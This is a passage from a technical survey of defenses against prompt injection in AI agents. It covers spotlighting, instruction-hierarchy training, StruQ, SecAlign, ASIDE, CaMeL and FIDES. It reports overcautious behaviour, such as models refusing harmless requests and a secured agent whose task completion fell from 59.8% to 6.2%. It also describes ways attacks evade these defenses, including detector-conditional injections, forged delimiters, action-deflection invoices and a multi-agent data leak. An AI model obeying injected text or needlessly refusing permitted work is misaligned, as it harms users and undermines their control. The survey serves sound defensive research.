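Known-answer detection is vulnerable in a similar way, because the content and the test instruction share a prompt. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that injected text can make the model repeat the secret when the test instruction is present and follow the attacker when it is absent. Training the detection model to be easier to hijack makes this worse, because the model also follows the injected condition more readily. Liu, Jia and colleagues had detected every instance of a simple attack of this kind, but detection fell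 as low as 1.5% against the later version.

An attacker may not need to plan the condition. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search with no information about the defense succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B because it happened to find text that worked only in the real run.

### Attacks that change a detail

Behavioral tests also have trouble with attacks that alter only the details of a planned action. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these attacks action-deflection. If a forged invoice only states the wrong account number, there is no tool call for CheckTool to detect and no competing instruction for DataSentinel to detect. ParseData extracts the number because it is in the right format, and AttriGuard's rewriting preserves it as a fact. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their own defense has this gap, using the example of a false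 address for a doctor whom the user wants to pay.

MELON can catch some of these attacks. If an unrelated email tells the agent to send the plumber's money to another account, the masked run may make the same payment and produce a match. MELON is much less likely to catch the attack when the false detail appears as plain information. It also compares only tool calls, so it misses attacks that work through the agent's answer, such as persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. Such attacks made up 48 of the 66 successful attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined.

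Whether a changed detail is an attack can depend on who changed it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues point out that a biller is entitled to set the amount on its own invoice, so a higher figure there is not an injection, even if the bill is unfair. The same change is an attack if it comes from an unrelated email. Rerunning the model can show that the agent relied on the new amount, but not whether the person who set it had the right to do so.

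## Labeling untrusted text and training models to give it less authority

The harness runs every tool call, so it can usually identify text that came from outside, such as an email or a web page. Developers can use this information to mark outside text in the prompt, train the model to give it less authority, or change how the model represents it. All three methods rely on the model to take a passage's source into account. Simply ignoring outside instructions is wrong when the user has asked the agent to follow a document.

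### Marking outside text in the prompt

Spotlighting marks outside text so that it looks different from the rest of the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms. In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model never to obey instructions in the marked text. The table shows a harmless sentence from an invoice in all three forms.

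| Form | What the software does | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts symbols before and after the text | `<<Your balance is due on Friday.>>` |
| Datamarking | Replaces each space with a symbol | `Your^balance^is^due^on^Friday.` |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in a standard code, here base64 | `WW91ciBiYWxhbmNlIGlzIGR1ZSBvbiBGcmlkYXku` |

Delimiting marks only the two ends of the text. An attacker who learns the symbols can write the closing one early and make whatever follows look trusted, so Hines and colleagues advise against this form. Datamarking places marks throughout the text, but if the software only replaces spaces, an attack written without spaces will contain no marks. They therefore suggest inserting the marks at random points and choosing a new marker for every prompt. An attacker has a 1 in *N*ᵏ chance of guessing a marker of *k* characters from a set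 of *N*, or 1 in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20.

Defenders who encode untrusted text need to choose the code carefully. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker could therefore send an instruction already encoded in ROT13, and the defender's own software would make it readable. Base64 doesn't have this weakness, because applying it twice doesn't restore the original.

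Hines and colleagues tested the method on models from 2023, using 1,000 documents that each contained an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. With no defense, the attack worked 50% to 60% of the time when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents. A warning in the system prompt barely helped. Delimiting cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

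Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks, but encoding reduced them a lot because the model made mistakes when decoding the text. GPT-4 handled encoded text well, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. All the attacks were variations on one blunt command, the models had no tools, and an attack counted as successful only if the model returned the keyword and no summary.

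Hines and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests a reason. The Gemini researchers inserted a marker into emails every eight characters and found that the markers helped mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger injections. If that is generally true, markers may protect a model without helping it much to identify where the text came from, and they may be less effective against requests that contain no such phrases.

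Microsoft uses spotlighting in its own systems and classifies it as a probabilistic defense, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it fails. The company prefers deterministic defenses where it can build them, such as software that blocks a known way of leaking data regardless of what the model writes. Microsoft also offers spotlighting to outside developers as part of Prompt Shields, its service for detecting injections.

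### Repeating the user's request

Another change to the prompt is sandwiching, in which the harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. If the user wants a summary of the plumber's email, the model reads the request, then the email, then the request again.

Repeating the original instruction after the email may help because models tend to give weight to the latest instruction. Under OpenAI's rules, the later of two conflicting instructions takes precedence if both have the same authority. A model that doesn't recognize the email's lower authority might therefore follow a request in it, and the repetition makes the original instruction the latest one again.

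In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tested a version of sandwiching that repeats whichever instruction ranks higher. It made GPT-5-Mini more likely to follow the right instruction but slightly reduced its capability. They then trained the same model to rank its instructions more reliably and retested several add-on defenses, including sandwiching. This time the defenses helped little, reduced capability more, and in some cases made the model less robust. Sandwiching is therefore most useful for a model that ranks its instructions poorly.

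Sandwiching also differs from spotlighting because it reflects the user's request. If the user says "do whatever this email asks," spotlighting's standard warning contradicts that instruction, while sandwiching repeats it. Repeating it lets the agent do its job but offers no protection against an unwelcome request in the email.

### Teaching a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) introduced the ranking that OpenAI now trains its models to follow. System messages have the most authority, followed by user messages and then tool outputs. OpenAI has since added a level for developers between the system and the user.

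A model should still follow some lower-ranked instructions. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fits the goals and rules of the higher-ranked ones, and misaligned if it opposes them or has nothing to do with them. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, a customer's request that it speak Spanish is aligned, and the chatbot should comply. Telling it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1 is misaligned, and so is asking it to explain fluid dynamics.

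To make aligned examples, Wallace and colleagues took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" and had a model split it into separate instructions about the poem, the language and the length. They placed these instructions at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to respond as if it had received the complete request. This teaches the model to combine compatible instructions from any level.

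For misaligned examples, the correct answer is the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. Wallace and colleagues started with examples of a model answering questions from search results. A second model, trained to confuse the first, inserted instructions into those results, such as a request to link to a certain website. The target answer stayed the same, so the first model learned to respond as if the insertion were not there.

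Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on both kinds of example. The model's defense against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and its general capabilities stayed about the same. It also became more resistant to attacks that weren't in its training, including injections in the output of tools other than the browser. Training worked much better than explaining the ranking in a system message. However, the trained model refused some harmless requests, mostly ones that the researchers had written to resemble attacks.

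In training, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a tool output as misaligned. This is stricter than the ideal behavior they describe, in which a model looking for a basketball score may follow a link that says to click for the score. They acknowledge this difference and list it as something to refine.

### Requests that don't conflict with anything

Guo and colleagues express the hierarchy as a rule for narrowing down the possible responses. Let *B*₀ be the set of all responses the model could give, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the top. Then

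*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows the instructions at each level if they are compatible with everything above, and ignores them if they aren't.

Suppose the plumber's email asks for $180 and the user asks the agent to summarize it. The agent can satisfy both requests by summarizing the email and paying the bill, so under a literal reading of the rule, it should pay. The rule gives the right result only if "summarize this email" also means "and do nothing else," which most users would intend but few would write.

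Wallace and colleagues avoid this problem by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned, so a request needs some support from the instructions above it. The literal rule only requires that a request not contradict those instructions, and an attacker can easily write one that doesn't.

Some agents do seem to fill gaps this way. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents with no instruction on some point follow suggestions in tool output, such as the fix proposed in an error message. A programmer would usually want that, but an attacker may be able to write the error message.

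### Hierarchy training for newer models

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways this training can go wrong. A model may fail an exercise because the instructions are complicated, rather than because it ranked them wrongly. If another model grades the answers, the grader can make mistakes. The model in training may also learn to score well by refusing everything.

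Guo and colleagues built the *IH-Challenge* dataset to avoid these problems. It consists of simple exercises in which a high-ranking message sets a rule that a short program can check, such as answering only "yes" or "no." An attacker model then writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the target model break the rule, tests it, and revises it based on the results. In some exercises, the request only looks forbidden. For example, the system message may give a password and say that it isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it.

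Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on these exercises, with the following results:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to injections, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance to injections, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The internal test uses a fixed set of attacks, so the perfect score is limited evidence of protection against other attacks, and the gain on the other injection test was only 3 points. Human attackers who could keep revising their attempts still succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks, down from 36.2%. The decline in the last row suggests that ordinary users would like the trained model's answers a little less.

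The exercises with harmless requests were needed to limit unnecessary refusals, although robustness scores alone would have favored leaving them out. When Guo and colleagues did so, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's score on tests for unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Training has had uneven results on small open models. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) tested models on identifying the language of a text when the context contained contradictory instructions. The contradictions lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 95.8 to 4.5, and training raised it to 70.7. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 100 to 0.6, and training raised it only to 15.2.

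The difficulty may come partly from training data that leaves out some kinds of conflict between instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) adds 9,544 examples in which each of two instructions tells the model to process the other as text. For instance, one message might ask for a translation of the next message, which asks for a word count of the first. The model has to carry out the higher-ranked instruction and treat the other as plain text. An agent faces a similar task when it summarizes an email full of requests. Two models trained on these examples followed the hierarchy better on four benchmarks and remained about as useful as before.

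*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how their instructions relate before answering. The training covers only system and user messages, so the paper doesn't show whether such reasoning would help with tool outputs.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is designed to let developers send a model its instructions and data separately, much as they send a database a parameterised query. It has two parts, a program that prepares the input and a model trained to read it.

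The program joins the instructions and the data with markers made of reserved tokens. To stop an attacker from forging the boundary, it first deletes any copies of those markers from the data. It repeats this step until none are left, because deleting one marker can join the text on either side into another.

The model learns what this boundary means only through training. Chen, Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on a public collection of instructions. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example included data, they added an instruction from another example to that data, sometimes after a fake answer to the real instruction. The training target was always the answer to the real instruction.

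Before this training, an attack that imitated a finished answer and then started a new task succeeded 96% of the time on both Llama and Mistral. Afterward it never succeeded, and the quality of ordinary answers barely changed. But when another model wrote a separate injection for each task, the attack still succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% of the time on Mistral. Of the injections it wrote against the trained models, 68% were closely related to the real instruction. The trained models had apparently learned to ignore familiar kinds of stray instructions, but not every instruction in the untrusted text.

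### Training on the wrong answer as well as the right one

StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that this isn't enough for a language model. In a classifier with two possible outputs, raising the probability of one lowers the other, but a language model can produce a vast number of answers, so making the right one more likely may barely reduce the probability of the answer an attacker wants.

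SecAlign trains on pairs of good and bad answers. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function for the task in the data, which is to determine whether a number is prime. The data also contains a planted question asking whether dinosaurs exist. The good answer is the code, and the bad answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. No human has to judge the answers because both come from the original training collection.

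The method uses direct preference optimization, a standard technique for training models on preferences. If π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to this input, and π₀(*y*) is the probability before training, the model learns to minimize

loss = −log σ( β log [π(good) / π₀(good)] − β log [π(bad) / π₀(bad)] ).

σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss shrinks as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. Comparing both probabilities with those from the original model discourages changes unrelated to the preference.

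StruQ and SecAlign greatly reduced the success of attacks that a computer search had optimized using the model's internals. With no defense, the strongest of these attacks worked 89% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%. SecAlign did not lower either model's score on a test of general instruction-following, but that test involved no tools, and later work on agents found very different results.

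### How a secure model stopped doing its job

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to the larger Llama-3.3-70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, and no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. But the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, so the attacks may have failed because the agent could barely complete any tasks.

SecAlign's training always put the planted instructions at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it read. This caused a problem in AgentDojo, where the user's request comes after several instructions in the system message. In one case, a user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, but the model treated the request as the injection and returned an empty answer. Li, Yu and colleagues found a similar positional shortcut in a StruQ-trained model.

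Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data and used answers written by the model itself instead of older ones from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Position of planted instructions | Source of the training answers | Clean utility on AgentDojo | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
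| No defensive training | None | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| End (original SecAlign) | text-davinci-003 | 6.2% | 0% |
| End | The model itself | 15.5% | 0% |
| Start or end | text-davinci-003 | 15.5% | 0% |
| Start or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Start or end (Meta-SecAlign) | The model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% |

Either change alone left the agent almost useless, but together they made it better than the undefended model. That improvement is specific to Llama-3.3-70B, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept repeating its calls before the training. On Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, Meta-SecAlign reduced the attack success rate from 26.7% to 2.2%, while clean utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%. The Qwen result is probably a better guide to what a developer should expect.

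Meta-SecAlign also seems to make a model better at handling instructions as text. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, the trained Llama model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, while the undefended model did so 19.8% of the time. An agent that summarizes a recipe or a list of chores needs this ability.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues compared their model, Meta-SecAlign, with two commercial models from 2025, placing the untrusted text in tool outputs. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, a test that hides unrelated instructions in the data for simple text tasks, the success rates were 52.6% and 74.6%, compared with 4.0% for the Llama version of Meta-SecAlign.

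If the commercial models had learned to disregard all instructions in tool outputs, they should have done well on both tests. The gap fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models mostly resist text that resembles known attacks. A more charitable explanation is that answering an extra harmless question does no damage, so the companies had little reason to train their models against it. Either way, a low score on AgentDojo doesn't show that a model ignores instructions because of where they came from.

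### Representing instructions and data differently

With all the methods so far, the word "pay" enters the model as the same list of numbers, called an embedding, whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email. The model has to infer the source from the surrounding markers. Some researchers have tried to encode the source in the embedding itself.

An early attempt, Instructional Segment Embedding, adds a learned set of numbers to each token's embedding according to the token's role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embedding of every token in the data by 90 degrees, by splitting the embedding into pairs of numbers and changing each pair (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*). This doesn't make the model larger, and developers can apply it to an existing model with some further training. The surrounding system decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker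 can't change a token's role by writing fake markers.

Zverev and colleagues tested the rotation on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained on ordinary instruction data with no attacks in it, so any gain would come from the rotation. For comparison, they trained the same models with markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. The rotation reduced the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on text tasks in the BIPIA benchmark and from 15.3% to 8.8% on its coding tasks. On attacks modeled on StruQ's, the rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% in one version and from 45% to 36% in another. Instructional Segment Embedding was hardly better than the markers.

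The averages combine very different results for individual models. In the first StruQ test, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral-7B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama-2-7B.

Another experiment shows that the rotation itself matters. Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words in a trained ASIDE model the embeddings of ordinary instructions and changed nothing else, and the model followed the injection almost twice as often. A simple classifier could also distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the ASIDE model's first layer, before the model had used any context.

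Yet the models still followed many injections. ASIDE guarantees that a model has information about each token's role, but not that it will refuse to follow instructions in untrusted text. Zverev and colleagues tested single exchanges in which every token had a fixed role, so their results don't show how the method would work in an agent that makes many tool calls.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The proof shows that such a model can't reliably recover where text came from, that untrusted text enters the calculations that control the model's behavior, and that a finite amount of training can't cover the infinitely many ways to word a request. ASIDE addresses the first problem but doesn't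 clearly solve the other two, because the model still processes rotated tokens together with the instructions and still has to learn how to treat them. Software outside the model can enforce a stricter separation by keeping untrusted text away from the part that chooses actions.

### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

These methods also depend on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that hierarchy training makes correct labeling a security requirement, because the model gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. Better training can therefore make a labeling mistake more harmful. For example, if a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat and it is labeled as user text, a model trained to obey its user more reliably may also be more likely to follow instructions in the email.

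But even a correct label may not determine what the agent should do. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues say that Meta-SecAlign offers no protection when the agent must decide which part of its input to follow, as it must when a user says, "Do whatever this email asks." The email comes from an outside source and has no authority of its own, but the user has given it some.

Suppose the plumber's email asks for payment of the $180 invoice and for a copy of the user's latest bank statement. A model that follows spotlighting's standard warning will do neither, because the system prompt, which outranks the user, forbids it to obey the email. A model that behaves exactly as in Wallace and colleagues' training on tool outputs will respond as if the email contained no requests, so it will have nothing to do. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, both requests are compatible with what the user said, so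 the agent should do both. Most users would want the agent to pay the invoice but not send the bank statement, and none of these approaches produces that result.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be much less useful. It is hard to tell from published scores how much less useful it would be, because most benchmarks leave out tasks in which the user asks the model to do what a document says. A trained model may well handle such tasks better than a literal reading of its rules suggests, since it has also learned from ordinary examples what people tend to want.

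One possible remedy is for the user to state how much authority a document has. Programmers face a related problem when a project's instruction file describes code that has since changed. A coding agent may follow the outdated file because it ranks as an instruction, while the code ranks as tool output. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* proposes adding a sentence to the user's own instructions that gives the existing code precedence. The code still ranks as tool output, but following it now carries out the user's instruction.

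A user could give a manual limited authority by telling the agent to follow its installation steps and nothing else. This is much safer than telling the agent to do whatever the manual says, although the agent still has to judge whether an unfamiliar download is really an installation step. Limiting authority this way doesn't help with a forged invoice, which can cause harm without containing any instructions.

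A developer could avoid these difficulties by putting the document in the user's message, where the model will readily follow it. The agent would then install the program or work through the to-do list, but it would also treat any sentence a stranger had added to the document as if it came from the user.

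## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions

A model can't obey an instruction it never reads, so several designs split the agent in two and keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. An email then has the same effect on that choice whether it reads like an attack or a routine memo. The drawback is that this model has to plan without knowing what the email says.

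### The dual-LLM pattern

Most of these designs build on one that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment." The controller is ordinary software that sits between the two models, runs the tools and stores their results.

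If the user asks for a summary of the plumber's email, the work goes like this:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and call it `$VAR1`.
2. The controller stores the email under that name. The privileged model sees the name but not the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
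5. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2` to the user.

If the email also contains a request for a bank statement, the quarantined model may try to comply, but it can only write text. The privileged model never receives the request. Willison lets the quarantined model's answer reach the privileged model only when software can confirm that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories, because a label such as "invoice" can't contain an instruction.

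Willison called his solution "pretty bad." It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if one programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. Users can also paste an attack into their own request, and a malicious summary can manipulate the user, for example by persuading them to copy private data into a website.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to send the document but depends on the quarantined model to find the address. An instruction in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the pattern protects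 the choice of actions but not details such as the recipient.

### CaMeL and the plumber's invoice

In the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the same researchers, led by Debenedetti, introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which is designed to protect the details too. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

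For "Pay the invoice the plumber sent yesterday," the program might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="plumber@example.com")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and the account number", email)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

| Line | What happens | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interpreter fetches the email, which the privileged model never sees | The text comes from an outside sender, and the user and the plumber may read it |
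| 2 | The quarantined model returns an amount and an account number in a fixed format | Both values inherit the email's record |
| 3 | The interpreter checks the payment policy before it sends any money | The recipient and the amount both depend on an outside email |

The result of the third line depends on the policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a strict one:

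always( call send_money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted) )

A value is "tainted" if it depends on an untrusted source, so this policy would stop the plumber's payment. The developer could have the interpreter ask the user to approve the payment instead. The program could also take the account number from the user's list of saved payees, which would leave only the amount in doubt.

If the invoice includes a request for a bank statement, the request has no effect because no line of the program fetches one. At worst, the quarantined model can return a wrong amount or account number. The list of permitted readers helps when the program handles private data. If only the user may read a bank statement, a policy can stop any call that would email it to the plumber.

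When the user only wants a summary, the program contains no payment step, so the email cannot trigger a payment. No part of the system has to detect that the email asks for money. Ma and colleagues observe that such designs instead need a clear specification of the actions the user intends.

CaMeL also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model sees the user's request but none of the emails. Reading an email is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

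### Information-flow control in FIDES

A CaMeL program is complete before the first tool runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time so it can adjust as it goes. FIDES uses labels to track information through the system, a technique that security researchers developed long before language models.

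Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a set of permitted readers. When the agent combines *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are trusted, and its readers are

*R*ₓ ∩ *R*ᵧ,

the people who may read both. If the agent combines an invoice that the user and the plumber may read with a bank statement that only the user may read, only the user may read the result.

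Software checks these labels before each tool call, using two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and its details are based on trusted data. Information may leave the system only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Developers can adjust these policies for each tool, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing its text to draw on a web search.

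The first policy would restrict an ordinary agent almost at once, because reading a single outside email would make its whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables, as the dual-LLM pattern does. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted from then on, and the policies will block consequential actions that it could have taken before.

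Costa and colleagues add a compromise for cases where the planner needs to know a little about the content. Suppose the user wants the agent to check the latest emails and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model answers "Is there a meeting request?" in a format that permits only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and time, then passes them to the calendar without reading them. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but can't fit an instruction into a yes or no. The developer has to accept that this small amount of untrusted information may influence the action.

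### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four applications. The table shows clean utility for an ordinary agent, the same agent with the policies switched on, and FIDES.

| Agent | Office suite | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
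| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the policies on, FIDES's average task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's, and 16 points higher with OpenAI's o1. It still finished far fewer banking and Slack tasks than an agent with no protection. Costa and colleagues found that most of the failures were intended. For example, many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

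Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent with no policies. Hiding the text reduced this to 21 for FIDES with its policies off, and those attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and acting on what it read. With the policies on, no attacks succeeded against FIDES.

The count of zero successful attacks excludes three that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successes, which Costa and colleagues removed after inspecting them. They made such corrections when, for example, the policy permitted the action or the attack changed only the text of an answer. They also labeled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A developer would have to label fields without knowing which ones attackers will use. The result shows that the policies work when the labels are right, which is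 all the design is meant to guarantee.

Costa and colleagues did not optimize FIDES for speed, and each question to the quarantined model adds a step. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL also ran much more slowly than filters and prompt-based defenses. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in published results, CaMeL and FIDES reduced completed AgentDojo tasks by up to 30%.

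Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also work at Microsoft, think this comparison is unfair. Products such as coding assistants ask the user to approve most consequential actions, while a benchmark lets the undefended agent take them freely. The researchers therefore count how often a person would have to step in. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control cut these interventions by a factor of up to 1.5, because the agent needed approval only when it couldn't show that an action was safe. The number of completed tasks did not fall.

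### What the separation guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee, control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if its tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches, and an email may determine which branch the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. CaMeL's second guarantee is that every tool call satisfies the policy, judged by the records of where the call's details came from and who may read them.

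FIDES guarantees that the policies hold, but it does not fix the plan, since the planner can read a variable's contents and change the plan. It blocks direct flows of confidential data but does not stop an observer from inferring information about that data from the agent's behavior. If a private file determines which of two public websites the agent visits, the owner of either site learns something about the file from the visit. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out most useful work.

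These guarantees hold only under certain assumptions:

- The user's request contains no text from an attacker.
- The planning model, the system message and the software behind the tools are trustworthy. Even then, the planner can make mistakes of its own.
- Every value starts with the right label.
- The policies cover every action that could do harm.
- The software tracks every way in which one value can depend on another.

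*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, found that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't fully meet the last condition. A program might set a value to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email mentions an emergency. If the email doesn't mention one, the value stays "no," and its record may show no connection to the email, even though the email determined the value. This is a fault in the implementation that better tracking could fix.

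Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious gap in systems where one agent gives work to others. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2, and told it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contained a request to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never read that request, but its program pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email.

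Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the data. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. With no defense, GPT-4.1 had a rate of 36.1%, which accounted for much of the average, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. Because the attacks were static, the guarantee provided by multi-CaMeL's design is stronger evidence of its security than the 0.0% attack success rate.

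Planning in advance seems to reduce performance less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest models tested. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one further point for those two models. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result.

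### Simpler patterns for narrower agents

A developer who needs an agent for one job may not need a custom interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, including the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL's approach, which it calls code-then-execute.

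| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing about the choice of action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | The details of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about its own document |
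| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted text only through variables | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | The values in the program |
| Context minimization | The system removes text, such as the user's original prompt, once the agent no longer needs it | Whatever the agent does before the removal |

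Map-reduce suits tasks such as finding a company's invoices for this month and emailing them to its accountants. An ordinary agent might open a malicious file and follow an instruction in it to send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, one model examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could still be listed as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same thing by submitting a fake invoice.

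Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents that can do less. This limits a customer service bot very little if it only chooses among links to help pages, but it would make an assistant meant to handle anything in an inbox much less useful.

### Newer versions and products

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests that map against rules about the whole run. In a security team's agent, for example, a rule might require the agent to obtain approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, after the agent had done most of the work. The new check detects it at the start and shows the planner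 a path that breaks the rule, so that it can repair the program.

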